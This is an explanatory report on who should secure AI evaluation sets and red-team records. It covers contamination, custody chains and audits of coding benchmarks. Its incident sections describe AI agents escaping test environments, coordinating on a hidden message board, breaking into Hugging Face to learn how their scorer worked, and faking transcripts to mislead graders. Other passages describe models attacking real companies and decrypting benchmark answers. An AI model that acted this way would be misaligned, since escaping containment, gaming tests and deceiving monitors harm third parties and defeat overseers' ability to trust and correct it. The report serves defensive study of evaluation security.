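# Who should set security standards for AI evaluation sets and red-team records

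## The material, its holders and the harm its loss can do

AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do and how it behaves, both before and after its developer releases it. Developers do much of this work themselves. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations separate from the developer, also do some, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They all accumulate test questions, answers and attack transcripts. If the wrong people read this material, some of it becomes worthless and some could help them cause harm.

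### Three kinds of material

An evaluation set consists of the tasks, reference answers and scoring rules used to measure what a model can do. *M-GATE* (2026) describes a harmless one, with tricky grammar sentences in several languages and English sentences for translation. Its makers publish the method, the results and some examples, but keep the live items private. Those items are a held-out set, which is all or part of an evaluation set kept from the developers whose models it tests.

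A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It often has the same form as an ordinary evaluation set. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. An easy challenge, such as finding the text in a mislabelled folder on a practice machine, would not teach anyone how to carry out an attack, but a harder one might.

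Red-team records are the prompts, transcripts, working attacks and reports produced when people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a tester poses as an engineer and persuades a recipe assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. The transcript is a red-team record, but it is harmless if the instructions contain only a preference for metric units. UK AISI's red-teamers either follow a set scenario or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Their records can therefore contain evidence of what the model can do as well as ways past its safeguards.

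### Four harms

The most familiar harm is that a test stops measuring what it should. If test items or answers appear in a model's training data, or the model can look them up during the test, a high score may reflect memory or lookup rather than ability. The field calls this contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that score inflation grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model.

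A test can fail even if its questions don't leak. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare the problem to Volkswagen's cars, which recognised the official emissions test from the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is under way and controls the system throughout. Dangerous-capability tests are also unusual in that a low score suits the developer. A developer that had the questions could train its model to refuse those questions or answer them badly.

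A leak can also spread hazardous knowledge. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's federal industry department (ISED), some evaluations may need detailed question-and-answer pairs on making weapons or conducting cyberattacks. The answers probably need more protection than the questions, because experts have already checked them.

Attackers can use this material to learn where a model is weak. ISED warns that fully publishing tests on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) would show the public how to attack the tested models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that attackers could also learn the weaknesses of safety classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

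Finally, a leak can expose both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. A developer wants to protect its architecture, training methods and unreleased models, while an evaluator wants to protect its questions and methods. Bucknall and colleagues express this in set notation, where P is what a party wants to keep private, R is what it requires from the other party, and the subscripts M and E stand for the model's owner and the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

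| Material | Test stops measuring | Hazardous knowledge spreads | Attackers learn weaknesses | Secrets get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evaluation set | Main harm | Rarely | Rarely | Evaluator's questions and methods |
| Dangerous-capability test | Yes | Main harm, where the items or answers are hazardous | Only if the model's responses leak too | Evaluator's methods, sometimes a government's knowledge of threats |
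| Red-team record | Yes, if the developer blocks only the recorded attacks | Yes, if the transcript contains harmful answers | Main harm | Developer's safeguards and unreleased models |

A public benchmark and a virology question set therefore need different protection. Anyone can already read the public benchmark, so it needs a guarantee that everyone is using the same correct version and a way to detect models that trained on it. Private but harmless items, like the grammar sentences, need secrecy only to keep the scores valid, and their makers can write new ones if they leak. New questions would also make a leaked virology test valid again, but people who had seen the old answers would still know whatever they had learned from them.

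The risk varies even within virology. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports results on two question sets from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. The 100-question Human Pathogen Capabilities Test focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. A single rule for all biology tests would be too strict for some or too lax for others.

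### A test can be wrong without leaking

Information security usually has three aims: confidentiality (only the right people can read the material), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it is there when needed). Discussion of AI tests is mostly about confidentiality, but a tampered answer key may do as much damage as a leak and is harder to notice.

ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. Suppose someone alters the reference answers to six of the 100 questions. The model would lose about five marks on average and score 78%, well inside the interval, so a reader who saw only the total would have no reason for suspicion. In the virology test, each question offers four to ten statements and the model must select exactly the right combination, so changing how one statement is marked is enough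 to spoil a question. On a dangerous-capability test, the lower score would make the model look slightly safer than it was, possibly putting it just below the level at which its developer had promised to add safeguards.

The same applies to the scoring rules. UK AISI has language models grade open-ended answers against expert-written rubrics, so a small edit to a rubric can shift every score even if the questions don't change. An honest mistake in the answer key or rubric would have the same effect.

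Availability matters because the time for testing is short. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI designs and approves its tests in advance so it can run them immediately. If getting access to the only copy of a test takes several days of approvals, or the one person with the key is on leave, the developer may release the model without the result.

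### One test, six custodians

Custody means responsibility for storing, copying, using, lending and destroying sensitive material, and for recording who has had it. The custodian of a copy is the organisation that has custody of it. An imaginary test of 100 questions on laboratory work with pathogens illustrates how quickly copies multiply. Its route between holders is a composite, but most of the steps have real counterparts, many in SecureBio's work.

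When a virologist writes the questions, her employer, such as a university, holds the first copy. A contractor takes a second copy to check the questions' quality and to establish a human baseline by having other experts take the test. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists both services among those SecureBio provides to developers. Every expert who takes the test also reads the questions, and deleting the files does not remove what they remember.

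The third copy goes to a hosting platform, perhaps with the answers encrypted, but encryption may not be enough. *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, recounts a report by Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on a benchmark question, found the full dataset on Hugging Face and worked out how to decrypt the solutions. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that the model under test should be counted as a possible intruder. Intruders can also target the platform itself, as they did in July 2026 when they got into Hugging Face's systems.

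The third-party evaluator loads a fourth copy into its harness, the software that gives tasks to a model, runs its actions and scores the result. Each run produces transcripts that pair the questions with the model's answers. These transcripts are a fifth copy, which may be more hazardous than the original if the model answered well.

When the evaluator sends questions through the developer's programming interface (API), they arrive in plain text, and any log the developer keeps is a sixth copy. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what customers send. Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether developers apply it to external evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that they do. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark were cautious with OpenAI's o3, running only a "semi-private" set and holding back the fully private one. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a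 privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer screen, rules out running its private test without an adequate guarantee against retention. Technical methods can also hide the questions from the developer altogether. None of these measures helps when the developer runs the test itself, as the Beam report describes for all 100 questions of the human-pathogen test, because the developer then holds the full set, a seventh copy.

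The regulator receives the eighth copy. SecureBio (2026) announced that, as a member of a consortium led by FAR.AI, it would integrate evaluations such as the Virology Capabilities Test into the European Commission's assessment framework. The consortium has to decide whether its other members see the questions.

That makes six custodians and eight copies, not counting backups. One precaution is to withhold part of the test. In its published principles for model assessment, SecureBio commits to sharing its holdout tasks with no external entity and to comparing models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks that circulate. A model that does much better on the circulating tasks has probably seen them. SecureBio also plants canaries, unique strings that reveal a leak if they later appear elsewhere.

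### Three access levels

Developers also give evaluators material, and the amount depends on the evaluator's level of access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. At AL1 the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning and with safety filters off, and receives basic documentation. AL2 adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data. AL3 covers the model's full internal workings and comprehensive documentation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defence think tank RUSI, adopts the same levels and explicitly puts the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in AL3. Charnock and colleagues stress that developers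 can offer much of this access through an API while keeping the weights on their own servers.

AL3 also includes the developer's internal test transcripts and collections of adversarial prompts. An evaluator at that level therefore holds the developer's red-team records. If the evaluator is a small non-profit, a burglary there could expose the weaknesses of a model that millions of people use.

### Secrecy against checking

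Secrecy protects a test but makes its results harder to check. *M-GATE* acknowledges that independent researchers cannot rerun its exact items and must rely on the published method, the examples and the evidence from human validation. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) objects that closed benchmarks give up scrutiny by the wider community, which makes it hard to tell why a score changed, and that developers can still try many versions in private and publish the flattering result. Errors in an answer key are also likely to last longer when few people can read it.

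The conflict is sharper for hazardous material because the results matter more. SecureBio runs a public dashboard of all its evaluation scores, which shows frontier models passing human-expert baselines. But very few people can read the questions in the non-public tests and judge whether they separate real laboratory skill from good guessing.

Evaluation material can also be partly open. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) grades benchmarks from fully public to fully closed, with public questions without answers and access for academics in between. ISED makes openness the default and suggests three tiers of detail, for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer that has to fix the problem. Where the data must stay secret, it wants evaluators to explain how they built and validated the set, perhaps with synthetic examples. Bucknall and colleagues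 find the case for open scrutiny compelling, but think that accrediting evaluators could supply some of the missing trust. That seems right, but accreditation is evidence about the organisation, and a competent organisation can still have some wrong answers in its answer key.

### Five decisions

In practice, setting the standard means deciding who grades the material, who writes the controls, who checks compliance, who grants access and who investigates a loss. A different body could do each of these.

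Everything else depends on how the material is graded, and experts disagree about the grading. At a National Academies discussion of information hazards, a speaker named Diggans described a review in which opinions varied widely with each reviewer's tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to prevail because the publications removed information until every reviewer was satisfied. He called for more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also faces this question. Its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* reported that about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats were awaiting an information-hazard review before release.

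Whoever holds the material often sets the controls. UK AISI combines existing government procedures with its own measures, including named need-to-know lists and code names for each company and each pre-release test. SecureBio follows an outside standard for evaluators, AEF-1, and adds its own practices. Checks on compliance are weaker. An evaluator that doubts a developer's promise not to log its questions has little leverage because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, the developer can withdraw from testing under a voluntary agreement.

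Access decisions can be informal. Researchers request the biology papers behind WMDP, a benchmark for methods that remove hazardous knowledge from models, through an online form, CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*. The form asks for names, affiliations and all collaborators, and forbids sharing the data further without permission. It asks applicants to send an email if they have not received the data within 24 hours. This quick turnaround is convenient for honest researchers, but it leaves little time for the careful vetting that ISED recommends for hazardous datasets.

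Responsibility for investigating leaks may be the hardest to assign. If a question from the imaginary pathogen test appeared on a public forum, a canary would confirm the leak, but it would identify the source only if each of the eight copies carried a different one. Without distinct canaries, someone would need the authority to demand access records from a university, a contractor, a hosting platform, an evaluator, a developer and a regulator, and would then have to compare them.

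## What security incidents show

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers and researchers store models and datasets, and copied files belonging to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators have all published accounts, which cover much of what the agents took, who noticed and who told whom. Three other cases are smaller or less well documented. Somebody left a copy of an older test open to the internet. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers, supplied test environments that had internet access, though everyone involved thought they had none. A contractor left guidance for training Anthropic's models in an open folder.

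| Case | Holder | What got out | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Hugging Face, on behalf of its customers | Private test files | Hugging Face |
| Open CyberGym copy, July 2026 | An unidentified customer of a cloud platform | Control of the application, but no useful answers | Hugging Face, while tracing the intrusion |
| Irregular's test environments, 2026 | Irregular, for several developers | No known test material, but models broke into real companies' systems | Anthropic, reading old transcripts |
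| Fine-tuning guidance, reported 2025 | A data contractor | Instructions to workers | The press |

The holders had mostly general duties. Hugging Face treated the files as ordinary customer content and promised to contact affected parties "as required". Irregular worked for developers as an outside partner. Even the benchmark's author could not say who had set up the open copy.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

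The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden flag as proof. OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity, to measure the most its models could do. The agents should have been working separately and without direct internet access, but they left the test environment and reached Hugging Face's internal systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

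According to the summary of Hugging Face's forensic timeline, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, an older benchmark from the same researchers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists some of what they took. Agents downloaded a 16 MB private CyberGym archive and put an encrypted copy in a public dataset. They also downloaded a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account, copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and read ten protected rows of a model evaluation dataset.

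The copying into public datasets is the worst part for the test's owners. A stranger could not read the encrypted archive without its key, but any rows uploaded in readable form were effectively published and could contaminate later models. Fixing the vulnerability in Hugging Face's systems does not undo that exposure.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which model was behind it.

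OpenAI didn't know that its own test had caused the attack either, and learned this only a week after the attack ended on July 13. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates this contact to July 16.) On July 19 an alarm went off about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

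Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. In OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the board or understand its importance. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board. They then restarted the cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

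After the incident, Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced credentials and set up alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, locked away the weights of the research model that had led the attack, and now clears each type of work separately before it can resume. These are sensible repairs to computer systems, but fixing the test would require finding out which tasks the agents copied, and replacing them or marking their scores as unreliable.

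### Answers or the scorer?

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its first disclosure. METR read the agents' written reasoning and came to a different view. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they hardly needed to steal it. But the published ExploitGym paper had led them to expect the scorer to check that they had obtained the flag by the intended route. They went into Hugging Face hoping to find other people's ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. METR judged this a more important motive than finding legitimate solutions, partly because many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible.

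OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check the agents had anticipated. It tested only for the right flag, so breaking into another company did not raise their score.

METR's explanation seems better supported, because it rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer their motives from their actions. OpenAI's later account partly agrees with METR's. It still describes a search for solutions, but adds that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the flag. However, what a model writes about its motives is imperfect evidence, and some agents may well have wanted the answers.

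In METR's account, the agents were looking for scoring rules and records of past runs, which people often store less carefully than answers. A custodian therefore has to protect more than the answer key. A university that locked up the answers but kept old logs in a shared folder would have left exposed some of the material the agents were looking for.

The incident also complicates the case for openness. Jingxuan He, one of ExploitGym's creators, told Doan and Anderson in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that his team had assumed models would look for shortcuts and had designed a mechanism to detect them. This is probably the check the agents spent days trying to defeat. Publishing the mechanism let other researchers judge whether the test was sound, but it also allowed the agents to plan around it.

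Faulty tasks made the incident worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) before then, and some of these may have no solution. This group accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could solve its task had little reason to look elsewhere. Checking that every task has a solution is normally done to ensure test quality, but here it would also have been a security measure.

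### The model as a threat to its own test

Rules for protecting tests are usually meant to stop people, such as a careless employee, a thief, or a developer tempted to train on the questions. At Hugging Face, the model being tested took the material. Smaller signs had appeared earlier. Jingxuan He had seen models cheat on ExploitGym, but only inside the test environment and the files provided. Anthropic had also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found and decrypted a benchmark's solutions.

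Hugging Face was not running OpenAI's evaluation, and ExploitGym's maintainers had no involvement in it. Neither had a say in whether OpenAI's safeguards were on or how well OpenAI had sealed its environment. Anyone who stores a test now has to consider every capable model that somebody else might be running on it.

It is also hard to make the model safer during the test without changing what the test measures. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. That is encouraging for ordinary users, though OpenAI made the measurement itself. An evaluator who wants to know the most dangerous things a model can do will often have to run the riskiest tests without such protections.

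The agents also threatened the records. Their reasoning shows that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and some developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set. All the examples it saw were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may be compatible if the logs accurately recorded false output, but the transcript would still mislead anyone relying on it. A red-team record is useful only if it shows what happened, so it needs protection from the model producing it, perhaps by logging network traffic and commands on a separate machine.

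METR openly acknowledges the limits of its own work. OpenAI defined the review period, though it and METR agreed on the seven questions, and it could remove any non-public information beyond the broad scope and terms of the review. The review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security breach extended. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the narrow window. The three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much text that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that it made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions. However, METR received over a thousand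 unredacted transcripts, far more than an outside reviewer normally sees. Its findings on the agents' behaviour deserve a good deal of trust, but they can't settle whether OpenAI looked after its test environment properly.

### The copy left open

On July 9, before the main attack on Hugging Face, an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions found a CyberGym application that a customer had put on Modal, a cloud computing platform. OpenAI found that the application required no authentication, and Jingxuan He told Doan and Anderson that anyone on the internet could reach it. Willison, however, mentions a weak access key. The agent took control of the application and looked for traces of an earlier run that might have solved its task, but found nothing useful. The agents then used the application as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal has said that its platform was not compromised, and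 OpenAI agrees that the damage stayed within the customer's part of it.

Jingxuan He explained that many copies of CyberGym exist because developers need them to test their systems. He said he did not know who had set this one up, so he could not have warned the holder or asked for a fix. This is normal for a public benchmark and harmless for most purposes.

A cyber test is different because its harness runs code. This copy held little or nothing worth stealing, so a custodian who asked only whether its questions were secret would have rated it low risk. It was dangerous because strangers could use it to run instructions on an unguarded computer. Benchmark authors could reduce the risk by shipping software that requires a password and blocks outside connections by default, which would protect even copies held by people they don't know about.

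### Irregular's test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases, all involving environments from Irregular. Each was a capture-the-flag challenge against a fictional target, and the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access. A misconfiguration had given it access without Anthropic or Irregular knowing.

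In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of its production data. In a second case, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, it broke into one company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

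Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three cases the next day. On July 27, Irregular learned of the fault in its own environment from Anthropic, its customer. Anthropic also tried to contact the three companies that day. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

Other developers were affected too. An opinion column in SC Media describes a separate OpenAI evaluation with Irregular in which a model also attacked a real site that shared a fictional target's name. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* summarizes its earlier coverage as three breaches at three labs with one vendor, and describes them as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than a series of separate model failures. That is a fair account of how the models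 got online, because one supplier's mistake can affect every developer it serves.

According to SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue in one evaluation scenario, but Anthropic wrote that each of its three cases involved a different fictional scenario. The two companies may be using "scenario" differently. The discrepancy still matters because a customer told about "one scenario" might check only the runs that used it and miss other affected runs.

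Even a careful search can miss cases. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

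Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure, in which models reasonably mistook real systems for simulated ones. After more work, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that they were on the real internet, and that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. An outside investigator might have reached that view sooner. METR is now investigating all four cases under an agreement that lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information, so its investigation is close to an embedded assessment.

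None of these accounts describes anyone stealing Irregular's test material. The harm fell on companies that had no part in the testing, and securing the questions perfectly would not have protected them. Preventing escapes like these requires containment, meaning controls that keep the model in, which differ from the controls that stop unauthorised readers from getting the material. Defending against the Hugging Face attack required both. A standard for test custody should cover the overlap, such as whether a model can look up the answers on the internet, without claiming to solve containment as a whole.

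An escape can, however, turn a custodian's routine test log into a file of stolen secrets, because the transcript may contain any credentials the model extracted from a real company. Anthropic published a lightly redacted transcript of the software-package case but held back others to protect the affected organisations. It found the incidents only because it had kept its transcripts, which is a strong argument against applying "zero data retention" to everything, even though deleting such logs at once would be safest for those organisations. A better rule might be to keep the records for a fixed period, under tight access, with somebody responsible for searching them.

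### Who wrote the new rules

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that an earlier company-wide security drive had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model's own API, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should have the model look for ways out of the environment under close supervision beforehand, confirm that the tasks can be solved, state clearly what is out of bounds, and monitor runs live so that they can stop any that go wrong.

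These are good practices, and Anthropic applies them to itself. But a developer wrote them after an accident, for the organisations that test its models. An evaluator that works with three developers could soon have three such lists to follow. The practices also deal mainly with what the model might do to the outside world, so an evaluator could follow all of them and still keep its test questions on an unencrypted laptop.

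Government testers face the same risk. On August 4 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A rule requiring sealed environments would not have helped unless it also covered tests that need a connection.

The SC Media column argues that contracts should require evaluators to notify a customer when they find a serious fault in equipment the customer's test used, no matter whose test revealed it. According to the column, evaluators usually have to notify a customer only if something goes wrong in that customer's own test. Under the proposal, the evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, including the harness version, the network settings actually in effect, the target list and the model's safeguards. If a fault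 turned up three months later, the evaluator could then identify the affected runs without reconstructing them.

This is one columnist's view, but the Irregular cases support it. The same record would also help after a theft. If questions leaked from an evaluator's harness, every customer would first want to know whether its own runs had used the same setup.

### Contractors and unnoticed losses

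Carelessness can expose sensitive material even without a capable model or a clever attack. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Surge AI, a data contractor, had left guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models where outsiders could open it. This was training guidance, not an evaluation set, but contractors also handle test questions and can share them just as carelessly. The developer's own security would not prevent this.

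Somebody discovered and chose to disclose each of these cases, or a reporter found it. Most of the detail comes from companies with reputations to protect, and nobody has counted the undetected losses. Such losses are probably common, judging by how these cases came to light. Two of the companies that Claude broke into had not noticed, and Anthropic's first search missed an incident that was already several months old. Hugging Face did catch its intruders, but they had made about 17,600 recorded actions in under five days. An employee with valid access who copied a question file once would leave a single log entry, if the custodian kept logs.

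## What experiments and audits show about leaked tests

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much a leak changes a model's score, which these incidents don't show. Audits of two public benchmarks show what happens in practice. They also found faults that secrecy would not have prevented.

### How far a leak moves a score

Let c be the share of items that leaked, p the model's success rate on items it has not seen, and q its success rate on the leaked ones. Then:

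observed score = (1 − c)p + cq

Suppose 20 items of a 100-item test have leaked. A model that can solve 40% of such items without having seen them gets 95% of the leaked ones right because it has memorized the answers. It solves 32 of the 80 unseen items and 19 of the 20 leaked ones, for a score of 51%. The leak adds 11 points, or c(q − p), where c is the share of items that leaked, q is the model's accuracy on leaked items, and p is its accuracy on unseen ones.

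Anyone who knows which items leaked can see that the model scores 95% on those and 40% on the rest, a gap that would almost never arise by chance, even with only 20 leaked items. Someone who has only the total sees 51%, which is also the expected score for a model that had seen none of the items and had a true success rate of 51%. Ten leaked items and a true rate of 46% would give almost the same total. The total alone can't determine how many items leaked, how well the model scored on them, or what its true success rate is.

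Comparing leaked items with the rest works only if both groups are about equally hard. They may not be, since people might discuss easier or more famous questions more often. A custodian can avoid this problem by choosing at random which items to hold back before anyone outside sees the test.

The formula also applies when a developer trains its model to fail the leaked questions, which is the worry with dangerous-capability tests. In that case q is lower than p. In the table, 20 of the 100 items are leaked and the model's true ability varies.

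| True success rate | Score if the model remembers leaked answers (q = 95%) | Score if the model fails leaked items on purpose (q = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 9% |
| 40% | 51% | 33% |
| 70% | 75% | 57% |
| 90% | 91% | 73% |

Memorizing answers inflates weak models' scores the most, while failing on purpose conceals the most ability in strong models, the ones dangerous-capability tests are meant to catch. A leak that hardly matters on a coding leaderboard, where the best models already score 90%, could therefore be serious on a test of weapons knowledge.

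A single value of q is a simplification of real leaks. A model's training data may contain a question without its answer, or contain both only once among billions of other documents.

### Leaked items in two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to report progress. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that led the company to stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

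OpenAI first became suspicious of its own model when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter that the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from Django's release notes.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three other models had memorized, namely GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns for questioning. One judge model graded every reply, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. In one example, Gemini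 did so when given only the task's identification number.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score. Without those numbers, nobody can fill in c and q. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up about 6% of the set, so if GPT-5.2 solved them all only because it remembered them, that would have added about six points to its score, as much as the best published score had gained in the previous six months. But it may have guessed some of the answers, and memory may also have helped with easier tasks. OpenAI's claim that improvements increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the published figures are not enough to establish it.

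A model can also look up the answers during the test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying official fixes from the history stored with the code. Those answers account for about 20 percentage points, so without copying it would have scored between about 61% and 81%, depending on how many of those problems it could have solved unaided.

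The second audit examined EVMbench, which OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026. EVMbench tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit weaknesses in smart contracts, the programs that control cryptocurrency. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such programs, published its review less than two weeks later. The benchmark uses 120 vulnerabilities from 40 earlier audits, mostly public contests held in 2024 and 2025. The best-performing models' training data ran to May or August 2025, so it probably included many of the contest reports.

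OpenZeppelin inferred this from the dates and did not test what the models remembered, so its evidence is weaker than OpenAI's. It also accepted that a model trained on a report may still miss the problem. But it was right that EVMbench's precautions could not undo the exposure. Blocking web access during the test stops models from looking up the reports, but they can still draw on what they memorized in training. EVMbench's canary helps developers keep the benchmark's own files out of future training data, but it does not cover the reports already in circulation.

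In both benchmarks the answers were public before anyone built the test, so better storage could not have made them secret. A custody standard should therefore cover where the items came from as well as how the custodian stores them. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks, such as those in its GDPval benchmark, which experts in each field write and trained reviewers grade. It admits that this takes a lot of resources.

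### Faulty items

In the other half of its audit, OpenAI looked for faults in the test problems rather than leaks. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 cases the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 26 they checked for features that the description never mentioned. The other seven had assorted faults. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

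Those 82 problems make up 16% of the full set. A model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The 59.4% should not be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model tended to fail. For the same reason, the audit was likely to catch tests that reject correct solutions but would mostly miss tests that accept wrong ones. (Wang and colleagues say the audit found tests that wrong solutions could pass, which is the reverse of what OpenAI reported.) Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

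These faults had survived an earlier expert review, so one careful review before release is evidently not enough. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems, and only 500 got through.

OpenZeppelin also found faults in the part of EVMbench least likely to have leaked, the audits dated after August 2025. Four vulnerabilities listed there as severe cannot be exploited. One depends on a subtraction below zero wrapping round to a huge number, but the version of the programming language in use stops the program instead. An agent that correctly reported no problem there would lose marks.

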